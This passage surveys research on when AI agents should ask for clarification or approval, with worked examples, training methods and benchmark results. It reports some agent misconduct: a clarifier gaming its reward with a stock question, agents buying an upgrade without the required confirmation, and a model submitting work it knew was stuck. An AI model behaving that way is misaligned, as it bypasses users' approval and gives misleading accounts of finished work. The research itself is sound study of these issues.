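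Consistent answers can also look random. Suppose a robot can push doors open but not pull them, and can't tell the two kinds apart. Its supervisor lets it try every push door but no pull doors. If there are equal numbers of each, the robot receives approval half the time. It never becomes confident, so it keeps relying on its supervisor even at doors it could open.

The opposite error can occur if the reason for refusing is rare. Suppose the user would refuse one deletion in 200, always because a colleague still needs the branch, and the agent has no information about what colleagues need. Its estimate of the refusal rate will settle at 0.5%. Asking is worthwhile only above 1%, so the agent stops asking and loses 0.5 per deletion on average. If it could recognize those branches, it could ask only about them, and its average loss would fall to 0.005 per deletion.

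Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, give the robot a way to find the missing reason behind a person's responses. The robot looks for an action that it has tried at least 30 times in the same situation without being able to predict the person's response. It then checks which feature that its sensors record but its model leaves out best matches the pattern of responses. It trains a new predictor with that feature on three-quarters of the past feedback, and keeps the feature if the new predictor does sufficiently better than the old one on the remaining quarter.

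In a new version of the campus simulation, the robot at first considered only the traffic at crossings and whether doors were open. The simulated supervisor also considered visibility, the size of each door, and whether it opened by pushing or pulling. To make the test harder, Basich and colleagues included misleading features, such as a door colour that matched door size in one building. With varied deliveries, the improved robot reached the best level in nearly every situation, while the original version barely improved across the whole campus. On a single repeated delivery, the original never reached the best level in even 40% of the situations it had visited, although it received over 100 more feedback signals than the improved robot.

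On the repeated delivery, however, the improved robot found no missing feature for crossings, because it used only one crossing and had no others to compare it with. The method also requires that the robot's sensors record the relevant feature. If the user is refusing because of a conversation with a colleague, the repository won't contain the reason, so the coding agent should ask for it after the first refusal instead of searching.

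### A coding agent that learns when to check in

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to a coding agent. After each of the developer's decisions, the agent updates a simple statistical model that scores proposed actions on 13 features, such as the size of the change, earlier approvals and refusals, and whether the change affects security. Depending on the score, the agent goes ahead silently, goes ahead but lists the action for later review, or stops to ask. For instance, three refusals on one file make it more cautious about similar changes, and five approvals on another make it less likely to ask about that file.

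The formula for straight approvals gives a one in seven chance of refusal after five approvals. With no other evidence, going ahead would make sense only if a mistake were less than seven times as bad as interrupting the developer to ask. That may be true of a small edit that the developer can undo, but not of the branch deletion.

Hedwig has two safeguards against learning too much from past approvals. Developers can set fixed rules, such as never writing to a certain folder, which no number of approvals can override. They can also withdraw the trust the agent has gained for one area of the code without erasing everything else it has learned.

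Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 file changes with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. A language model judged that the cautious developer would want to review four of the changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with the same preferences written out as rules, asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. Hedwig always asks about some kinds of change, even for a trusting developer. The test is too small to show that Hedwig learns real developers' preferences.

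### When questions can safely thin out

The proof for competence-aware systems covers the robot's eventual behavior but not how much harm it does before then. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study whether an agent can phase out its questions when some mistakes are irreparable. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and multiplying these probabilities across all steps gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent aims to do nearly as well as the mentor and learns only from the mentor's answers.

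To use an old answer in a new situation, the agent needs some reason to think the old and new situations are related. Plaut and colleagues assume that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation adds a risk of at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, where *L* is a fixed number. For example, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray probably require the same response.

This assumption does not guarantee that the agent can safely phase out its questions. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks falls towards zero, its worst-case chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100% as the task gets longer, even if the mentor would never cause one.

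The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and picks the safe action in each one independently, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong, which makes roughly 450,000 wrong actions. If *L* is 1, each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of about 1 in 40,000, so the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

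The agent can ask less often over time if the mentor follows a simple enough pattern. The agent must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's and has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy matching every possible way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. The situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary could choose them freely, the set would need a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement.

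Under these conditions, the agent can learn a policy from questions it asks at random. Before acting on that policy, it looks for a past answer in which the mentor chose the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks the mentor if it finds none. As the task gets longer, both its added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to tasks in which an action can permanently change what the agent can do later. The agent now has to achieve something as well as avoid disaster. Under similar conditions, both its average shortfall from the mentor's results and its rate of asking approach zero.

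The rate may fall extremely slowly. The upper bound on the number of questions over *T* steps grows in proportion to:

*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2))

Here *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one feature and 534,000 with ten. With ten features, the bound falls to one question per hundred steps only after 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement over a constant rate is slight when there are many features, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

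The agent also has to observe its situation fully and measure distances between situations perfectly. The coding agent, for example, must measure a colleague's branch as far from the user's own branches, even if it has a similar name, age and contents. The result describes the agent's performance only relative to its mentor's, so an agent with a careless mentor may be just as careless.

### Random checks below a threshold

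An agent that has stopped asking may never find out that it stopped too soon. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, address this by having the agent still ask occasionally at random. They want the agent to ask as rarely as possible while limiting the missed-support error, which is the share of cases where the agent acted alone among those where help would have materially improved the result. For approval questions, help matters when the user would have said no, so the error is the share of unacceptable actions that the agent takes without asking.

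The agent scores each case from 0 to 1 by how likely it is that help would matter, and asks if the score reaches a threshold. Below the threshold, it still asks with a fixed probability. Whenever help turns out to have mattered, it adjusts the threshold. Suppose it asks about 10% of the cases below the threshold, the target error is 10%, and the step size, which controls how fast the threshold changes, is 0.01. If the case scored above the threshold, the threshold rises by 0.001, so the agent will ask slightly less. If the case scored below it and the agent asked at random, the threshold falls by 0.08. The fall is much larger because for each such case the agent catches, it misses about nine others.

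Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error stays below the target plus a margin, whatever the cases are like and however good or bad the scores are. The margin shrinks as the agent sees more cases in which help mattered. With the settings above and 95% confidence, it is 77 percentage points after 1,000 such cases, about 20 after 10,000 and 6 after 100,000. If users would refuse 5% of deletions, it would take two million deletions to reach 100,000 refusals. The guarantee is therefore of little use to an agent that works for one person, although the error may settle much sooner in practice.

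Kiyani and colleagues tested their method with three older models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics. They first let each model decide when to get help, then used its error rate as the target for their method. The method's error rate did settle at the target. When the method learned its scores from the text of each task, it asked for help less often than the model had in all 12 combinations of model and task. Scores based only on the model's stated confidence were unreliable, and sometimes led to far more requests than letting the model decide.

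A low error rate may not be enough protection if some mistakes are much worse than others, because the method counts all missed cases equally. The random checks offer little protection by themselves, since an agent that asks about 10% of the actions scoring below the threshold still carries out nine in ten of the unacceptable ones. The agent also has to recognize when help mattered, which it can't do if the user approves a bad action by mistake.

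### Accepting, overriding or consulting

Random checks take up much of the person's attention with cases from which the agent learns nothing. *Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2022) describes a method that chooses questions partly by how much the answers would improve later decisions. In the paper's main example, a junior doctor makes a diagnosis, and a program can accept it, replace it with its own, or consult a senior doctor. The program learns the correct diagnosis only if it consults the senior doctor.

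A short-sighted program picks whichever option has the lowest expected loss for the current patient. Suppose there are three possible diagnoses, and the losses are 1 for a wrong diagnosis, 0.1 for overriding the junior doctor, and 0.6 for consulting the senior doctor. The program then consults the senior doctor only if it estimates that the junior doctor's diagnosis has less than a 40% chance of being right and its own best guess less than 50%. If it wrongly estimates 55% for its own guess, it never consults the senior doctor about such patients and can repeat the mistake indefinitely.

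The usual remedy in machine learning is to try different options occasionally. That works when every option produces feedback, but here only consulting does, so a program that experiments by accepting or overriding more diagnoses takes risks without learning anything.

Jarrett and colleagues instead lower the effective penalty for consulting when the answer would teach the program a lot. To estimate how much it would teach, their method, UMPIRE, compares several versions of the program's model that all fit the answers so far. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and one version gives the first a 95% chance while another gives it 5%. The expected information gain is about 0.7 bits, because the answer would help show which version is right. If both versions say 50%, the gain is zero, because they agree. A program that used only the average prediction couldn't distinguish these cases, since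 the average is 50% in both. As the model improves, the reduction in the penalty shrinks and the program goes back to weighing only the current case.

They tested UMPIRE on six datasets, including records of patients with Alzheimer's disease and cystic fibrosis, using random errors to simulate the junior doctor's mistakes. It had the lowest total loss on all six. Across 2,000 Alzheimer's cases, it wrongly accepted about 90 diagnoses, compared with 305 for the short-sighted program. A program that consulted about as often as UMPIRE, but at random, wrongly accepted 128, so UMPIRE benefited both from consulting more often and from choosing the right cases. The advantage was smaller when consulting carried a small penalty or the expert's answers were less predictable.

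Unlike Kiyani and colleagues, Jarrett and colleagues don't guarantee a limit on errors. They also treat all mistakes as equally bad and the expert's answers as correct. In the branch case, the user takes the expert's place and the agent's proposal takes the junior doctor's place, so the agent may override its own proposal but not the user's answer.

UMPIRE starts with only one example of each diagnosis, so it is least reliable early on. Jarrett and colleagues suggest starting from existing records instead. A coding agent could start from other users' past approvals, much as Wu and colleagues used the answers of similar people. It could then ask more often until it has enough answers from its own user.

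## Training language models to ask

Developers usually make a language model helpful through preference training. A rater ranks several possible next replies in a conversation, and the developer adjusts the model to make the higher-ranked replies more likely. This does little to reward questions. Suppose the user has typed "clean up old branches" and the rater has to choose between "Done, I removed 12 old branches from your machine" and "Did you mean local branches or remote ones?" The first reply appears to complete the task, and the rater never sees the result that the question would have led to.

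In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that models tend to pick one reading of an ambiguous request and answer it because raters judge each reply only on the conversation before it. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) adds that raters who judge one reply at a time rarely see conversations in which a question helped. An experiment in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) is consistent with this. The more preference training a small Mistral model received, the less the timing of its clarifying questions matched that of people's. Earlier training on example conversations had no such effect.

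### Scoring a question by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi address this by simulating the next turns of the conversation before ranking the model's possible responses. They use factual questions that people have interpreted in different ways, so each has several correct answers, and they treat each answer as the one a different user wanted. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question according to the answer they have in mind, and the model then gives that user a final answer. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted.

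Suppose three users mean three different things by the same request. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, so it scores 1/3. A question that lets the model satisfy two of them scores 2/3 and ranks higher. A question that lets it satisfy only one ties with the direct answer, and ties go to the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

The test used 1,960 questions and scored models out of 100 for finding the answers users wanted without adding wrong ones. A Llama 3 model that answered directly scored 24.8. Versions that always asked first scored 30.9 after training with ordinary ratings of single replies and 36.5 after training with completed exchanges. The other two models in the study gained about 4.5 points from the same change in training.

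Some of the benefit of asking may have come from hints in the simulated users' replies. Even on questions with only one meaning, the Llama 3 model that always asked scored 42.9, compared with 31.2 for answering directly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking questions can help a model find correct answers in general. But their simulated users knew the correct answer, so their replies could have narrowed the possibilities without stating it.

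Teaching the model when to ask was harder. When a Llama 2 model could choose whether to ask, it asked about 56% of the questions and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for asking about a random 56%.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead and apply the idea to every kind of reply. A simulated user and the model continue the conversation several times from each candidate reply, and the reply's value is the average of:

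task success − penalty for length + interactivity

The penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. In one case, a user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One reply gave code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested, and the other asked about the user's preferences. A judge rating immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Once the simulation included the next two turns, the question scored much higher because it led to a correct function.

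The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy on hard mathematics problems was 11.0% before training, 12.5% with a prompt that encouraged questions, and 16.5% after the best version of the training. On coding problems, the figures were 9.3%, 11.0% and 14.0%. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, those who used the trained model took 10.4% less time than those who used the untrained model and 15.6% less than those who used the prompted one. One participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over."

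### Rewarding the information in the reply

If an agent asks three questions and the task succeeds, the final result doesn't show which question helped. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, therefore give each question its own reward. They train a small second model, the clarifier, to work alongside a customer-service agent. Each time the agent uses a tool, for instance to look up an order, the clarifier either stays silent or asks the customer one question. The tasks come from τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline requests, which includes a full written description of each customer's goal. The agent can't see that description, but the training program can:

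reward = (1/*L*) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)]

Here P is the probability that the clarifier's own language model gives to the text of the goal, and *L* is the length of that text in tokens (word pieces). The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal easier to predict.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for gray leather ones in size 10, using a gift card. The conversation has covered the shoes but not the payment.

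| The clarifier's choice | The customer's reply | Average log-probability of the goal, before | After | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which payment method to use | Gives the gift card's number | −3.265 | −2.615 | 0.650 |
| Ask whether the customer still wants the gray pair | Says yes and repeats the request | −3.265 | −3.319 | −0.054 |
| Stay silent | None | −3.265 | −3.265 | 0 |

A reward of 0.65 means that each token of the goal became about 1.9 times as probable on average.

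The training loop has four steps:

1. The clarifier writes eight candidate responses to the same point in a conversation.
2. A simulated customer, played by a larger language model, replies to each question.
3. The program computes the rewards, subtracts the group's average from each and divides by the group's spread.
4. It adjusts the clarifier to make responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

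If the three choices in the table formed a group, the average would be 0.20. Training would make the payment question more likely and the other two choices less likely, with the largest drop for the redundant question. In a group that contained only silence and redundant questions, silence would be above average, so the clarifier would learn to stay silent.

With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the success rate was 15.4% without a clarifier, 14.9% with the untrained clarifier and 17.8% with the trained one. Training also cut the number of questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. When Deng and colleagues prompted five much larger models to act as clarifiers, the agent's success rate ranged from 11.9% to 18.1%, and the models asked 2.7 to 5.1 questions per task. The agent succeeded only 18% of the time even when the customer explained everything at the start, so better questions could hardly have raised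 its success rate further.

The individual results for five agents average 23.6% without a clarifier and 27.0% with the trained one. This 3.4-point gain is slightly smaller than the 3.7 points reported in the abstract. The test had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so a three-point gain on the airline tasks is only one or two tasks.

### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, a method for training a model to answer questions about material such as financial tables. CIGAsk rewards the model's decision to ask for clarification separately from the quality of its clarifying question. For example, a user might ask for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019.

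The model earns up to 1 point for its final answer, depending on how many words match the correct one. For each clarifying question, it also earns 0.3 times the counterfactual information gain:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the user's reply)

The model's question stays in both versions of the conversation, so the gain depends only on what the user said. A frozen copy of the model computes both probabilities. When Li and colleagues let the model in training score its own questions, the scores shifted as the model changed, and its final result was 0.607 rather than 0.795.

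The last part is a bonus that depends on whether a human annotator marked the request as ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. It also loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear request, and gets 0 if it answers one directly.

Suppose the frozen copy gives the correct figure for 2019 a probability of 20%. If the model asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user's reply raises this to 80%. The gain is log 4, or 1.39, which adds 0.42 to the reward. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user repeats the request, the probability stays at 20% and the gain adds nothing. Both attempts also get the bonus of 0.3, which depends only on whether the model asked.

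Before this training, the model learns to imitate about 1,300 example conversations. It then makes five attempts at each request, with up to three clarifying questions per attempt, and training favours the better attempts. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the intended figure, but it is told not to state any numbers, to supply one detail at a time and to push back on vague questions.

The table shows results for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 1,952 requests about financial reports.

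| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Then rewarded for the final answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| With information gain but no bonus | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
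| With the bonus but no information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

About three-quarters of CIGAsk's lead over direct answering comes from training that hardly taught the model to ask. The bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking, and the information gain makes the questions more useful. A smaller model without the information gain asked about as often, but the answers that followed its questions were almost all wrong.

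CIGAsk still asks too much. About 16 in every 100 requests in this dataset are ambiguous. At the rates in the table, the model would ask a question for about 14 of those 16 and 22 of the 84 clear requests, so about six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. The same method did much better with a Gemma model, which asked a question for about 81% of the ambiguous requests and only 3% of the clear ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

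### How training goes wrong

In early experiments, Deng and colleagues used a cooperative simulated customer. The clarifier soon learned to keep asking "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", because the customer always answered with the next part of the goal. This earned high rewards in training but worked badly on harder tasks. They then switched to a stricter simulated customer that answers such questions with "No, that's all."

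An unreliable simulated user causes a different problem. When Li and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user instead of GPT-4o, only one of the eight replies they checked matched what the user was supposed to want. Good questions therefore often received no reward, and the trained model asked questions in response to only 46% of ambiguous requests. A 7-billion-parameter simulated user worked almost as well as GPT-4o.

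Real users also say less than simulated ones. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a person's replies to a household robot agent averaged 4.3 words, while the simulated user's averaged 30.2. The agent still completed 27 of 50 tasks with the person and 29 with the simulated user.

Losing part of a reply does more damage. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced about 40% of the sentences in users' replies with a marker for inaudible speech. The success rate of an agent trained with users who replied clearly fell by 12.7 percentage points on retail tasks and 10.9 on bookings. Training the agent with the incomplete replies did not reliably help. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask five times as often after a gap, but its success rate barely changed.

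The agent had trouble recognizing which gaps mattered. Bao and colleagues replayed 150 booking conversations from the point where a needed detail seemed to go missing. Restoring the lost reply raised success by 11 points. Asking the user once, at that point, to repeat the reply recovered 41% of this gain, but only 25% in the cases that passed a later check. Asking after every gap recovered 12% of the gain.

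One training method has the agent write down, before each action, what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. The training program then compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation. When replies were incomplete, the method raised the larger of two models' success rate on bookings from 74.8% to 81.5% in a single training run.

Training can also make a model ask more often on tasks it was not trained on. On reading questions outside its training data, the CollabLLM model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions but also on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 15% and 4% for GPT-4o. CIGAsk's training carried over less to other tasks, and the model asked about 6% and 9% of the time on two sets of general-knowledge questions.

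The opposite failure is to stop asking too soon. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed up to 15 details from the description of a picture and trained a model to recover them by asking questions. The reward was the share of missing details in its final description. With one question per missing detail, the model recovered 78% of them, compared with 28% before training. When it could decide when to stop, it usually asked fewer questions, and its recovery rate was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. During training it had always asked until the limit, so it had never practised deciding when to stop. Training with simulated users who could leave at any moment brought no clear benefit.

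The same model provides some of the best evidence that skills learned with simulated users carry over to people. In a study with 76 participants, each person described a picture and answered questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 with the untrained one, finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and got images closer to the original. Because the participants decided when to stop, the study tested the model's choice of questions but not its ability to decide when to ask them.

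How well training transfers to new tasks can depend on the reward. Deng and colleagues trained another clarifier using a language model's grades of its questions as the reward. It did as well as their main version on retail tasks, the kind it had trained on. On airline tasks, the success rate was 8.0% with this clarifier, 14.3% with no clarifier, and 17.3% with the main version.

### Approval questions

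Most of this work trains models to ask about missing facts, and the same rewards can discourage approval questions. In the sneaker example, the redundant question was whether the customer still wanted to go ahead. The customer said yes, as expected, so the reward was slightly negative. The reward would have been just as low if a mistaken exchange had been a disaster, because information gain doesn't measure the stakes.

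In another τ-bench task, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600. The clarifier asked what the budget covered only after the agent had bought the upgrade. The price was acceptable, but the agent had broken a rule requiring explicit confirmation first. The clarifier could not have reviewed the purchase in time to prevent it, because it is shown only what a tool has already done. Bao and colleagues also observed trained agents acting without confirmation, and note that their benchmarks' rewards don't capture whether an agent confirms first.

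A developer could try to fix this by rewarding the outcome, with a large penalty for a wrong deletion. But dividing by the spread of scores in each group of attempts, as Deng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both do, can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose the coding agent trains on many deletions, of which 95% are appropriate, and can't tell which ones. In each group, half the attempts ask first and half delete without asking. If the deletion is appropriate, deleting scores 10 and asking scores 9. If it isn't, deleting scores −100 and asking scores −1. After the division, the better choice gets +1 and the worse one −1 in both cases, so a difference of 99 points counts no more than a difference of 1. Deleting is the better choice 95% of the time, so the agent learns to delete without asking, even though asking averages 8.5 and deleting only 4.5.

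Without the division, the rare large losses would outweigh the frequent small gains, and the agent would learn to ask. Pranav M R and colleagues leave out the division, though their task has no comparable risk. The agent would also have to encounter enough bad deletions in training to learn from them.

### Training compared with calculating

A developer can instead have the agent calculate the value of each question at run time, as Dong and colleagues do. This requires no training data, but each decision takes more computation than it would with a trained clarifier, which only writes a question or stays silent. Most of a trained clarifier's computation happens beforehand. Deng and colleagues' clarifier took 7 to 12 hours on four graphics processors, and CIGAsk took about 22 hours on eight more powerful ones.

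Training also needs cases with a known goal or correct answer, and CIGAsk needs a label for every ambiguous request. For approval questions, the equivalent would be a record of which actions users accepted or refused after reviewing them carefully. Such records are hard to get because people often approve actions without reading them.

With either approach, the designer has to decide how much a question should be worth. In a run-time calculation, the utilities and the penalty for asking are explicit and can be changed for each task, whereas training builds them into the reward. CIGAsk's bonus, taken by itself, favours asking whenever a request has more than a one-in-three chance of being ambiguous. That threshold doesn't depend on the size of the bonus or the harm a wrong answer would do. To move it, the designer has to change the reward and retrain the model. SGP, a method that Li and colleagues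 use for comparison, avoids this by letting the designer steer the model with a cost setting.

*CLEAT* (2026) combines the two approaches. It estimates the value of clarification from paired continuations of a conversation and uses those estimates to train the model.

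## Measuring an asking policy

A success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent asks when it should. An agent that guesses which branches the user meant, and happens to be right, scores the same as one that asked. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to know beforehand which tasks call for a question and what it should be about. The usual method is to start with a complete task and take something out of it:

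1. Choose a task that the agent can do when it has all the facts, such as "delete the old branches on my machine, but leave the server alone".
2. Remove one fact or permission and keep a record of it. The request might become "clean up old branches", with "local only" as the record.
3. Run the agent on the complete request. The result is roughly the best that asking could achieve.
4. Run it on the shortened request with no way to ask. If it still succeeds reliably, it can guess or look up the missing fact, so the task doesn't need a question.
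5. Run it on the shortened request with a way to ask, and have a person or program answer from the record.
6. Add tasks where nothing is missing, or where the missing detail makes no difference, so that an agent can't do well by always asking.
7. Repeat the runs with different costs of asking, for instance slow replies, a limit on questions, or a user who doesn't want interruptions.

The evaluator can then work out how much of the lost performance the agent won back by asking:

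share recovered = (success with asking − success without asking) / (success with full information − success without asking)

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time with full information, 40% without asking and 65% with asking, then asking closes half of the 50-point gap caused by missing information.

The other measures come from the logs of each run. The evaluator counts missed and needless questions, and calculates what share of the questions concerned the missing fact. The evaluator also checks whether each question came before the first action that depended on the answer, and whether the agent used the answer. For example, an agent gains nothing by asking "Local or remote?" if it is told "local" and deletes the remote branches anyway.

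For example, suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks, and 40 of the tasks lack a fact that has two equally likely values. Agent A asks about the missing fact in 16 of those 40 tasks, guesses in the other 24, and gets 12 of them wrong. It completes the remaining 60 tasks without asking. Agent B asks one question in every task. It gets all 40 incomplete tasks right, but waits so long for needless replies that it runs out of time on 12 of the other 60.

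| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 88 | 88 |
| Missed questions | 24 | 0 |
| Needless questions | 0 | 60 |
| Precision: share of questions about a missing fact | 100% | 40% |
| Recall: share of missing facts asked about | 40% | 100% |
| Wrong results | 12 | 0 |
| Unfinished tasks | 0 | 12 |
| Net score if a wrong result loses 1 | 852 | 780 |
| Net score if a wrong result loses 100 | −336 | 780 |

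The net scores add 10 points for each correct result and subtract 1 for each question. The agents also tie on F1, at 0.57. F1 is a common way to combine precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Neither success rate nor F1 shows that one agent asks too little and the other too much. Agent A is the better choice only if each wrong result subtracts less than 7 points.

### Benchmarks with missing facts

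Evaluators can easily misjudge which missing details matter, so Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) determine this by experiment in *LHAW*. A language model removes one or two details from a working task, and agents attempt the new version several times without asking questions. Pu and colleagues call the missing detail critical if the agents never succeed, divergent if they succeed only sometimes or reach different end states, and benign if they reliably succeed. They discard versions that have become a different task, as when a request for users of a certain age becomes a request for all users.

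This left 285 variants, of which 121 are critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. They come from three existing collections of office work, code repairs and tool tasks. Gulati and colleagues later used them in their timing experiment. The table shows how often each model completed a tool task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Full information | Without asking | With asking | Share recovered | Runs with a question |
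|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 58% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 67% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 55% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 48% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 43% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 asked questions in nearly every run but recovered less than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked in fewer runs. A language model that graded the questions found over-asking in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions. On the code repairs, however, asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions and did not improve.

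Pu and colleagues also varied how disruptive a question would seem by adding a note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. When the note described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, the model asked 124 questions in 300 runs and earned 56.0% of the available partial credit. Without a note, it asked 186 and earned 62.6%. When the note described a user waiting to help, it asked 266 and earned 64.9%. The score therefore rose 6.6 points between 124 and 186 questions, but only 2.3 points over the next 80. Pu and colleagues measure efficiency as the average gain per question, which doesn't show how little the last questions add.

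In LHAW, the request has a gap from the start, but in real work people often discover what they don't know only after they have begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built around such discoveries. In half of them the agent changes real software, and in the other half it answers a question by querying a database. Each task contains three to five blockers, which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information that the agent can't resolve alone. One database question, for instance, refers to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions resolved 11% of the blockers when it had only the task description and 61% when it could explore the database.

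HiL-Bench's main score, Ask-F1, penalizes both missed questions and needless ones. It is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of blockers the agent resolves by asking, and precision, the share of its questions that resolve a blocker. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is about 15%. The success rates in the table again count success within three attempts.

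| Model | Database: full information | With asking | Recall | Precision | Software: full information | With asking | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

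The success rates understate how well the models ask, because one unresolved blocker fails the whole task. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four blockers will resolve all four in only 13% of attempts. With three attempts, it has a 34% chance of doing so at least once. Recall is a fairer measure, but no model resolved more than 36% of the blockers in the software tasks.

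Models can also recognize that information is missing and still not ask. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway. The GPT models rarely acknowledged being stuck and usually proceeded on a wrong assumption. Training may reduce both habits. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding questions that addressed a blocker and penalizing others. Its precision and recall improved on new tasks, though less on the kind of task it had not trained on.

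Every HiL-Bench task requires the agent to ask several questions, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent refrains from asking when no information is missing. LHAW's benign variants can show this. Newer models have since replaced all the models in both tables.

An agent may ask a useless question because it didn't notice that information was missing, or because it noticed but chose the wrong question. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests only the choice of question. Each problem lacks one fact, and the model picks a question from a list. For instance, if the problem is to find how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, the useful question is how many she had at first. The paper tested GPT-4o and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from Google. The models chose correctly more than 80% of the time in school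 mathematics but less than half the time in logic and planning, where they chose wrongly even on some problems they could solve when given all the facts. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later tests have also found that solving a problem and knowing what to ask are different skills.

### Pricing each missing fact

QuestBench treats a fact as either sufficient or not. In Ask2Decide, the November 2026 benchmark of planning tasks from Tang and colleagues, each fact has a price, called its regret. It depends on how much a plan could lose, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for an unworkable one:

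regret = the smallest, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't)

Suppose a van may have to be back by 10:00. A plan that ignores the deadline is impossible if the deadline is real, so its loss could be 1. A plan that respects the deadline works either way but may be 5% longer than necessary, so its loss could be 0.05. The second plan has the smaller worst-case loss, so the regret is 0.05. If one plan were best whether or not the deadline is real, the regret would be zero.

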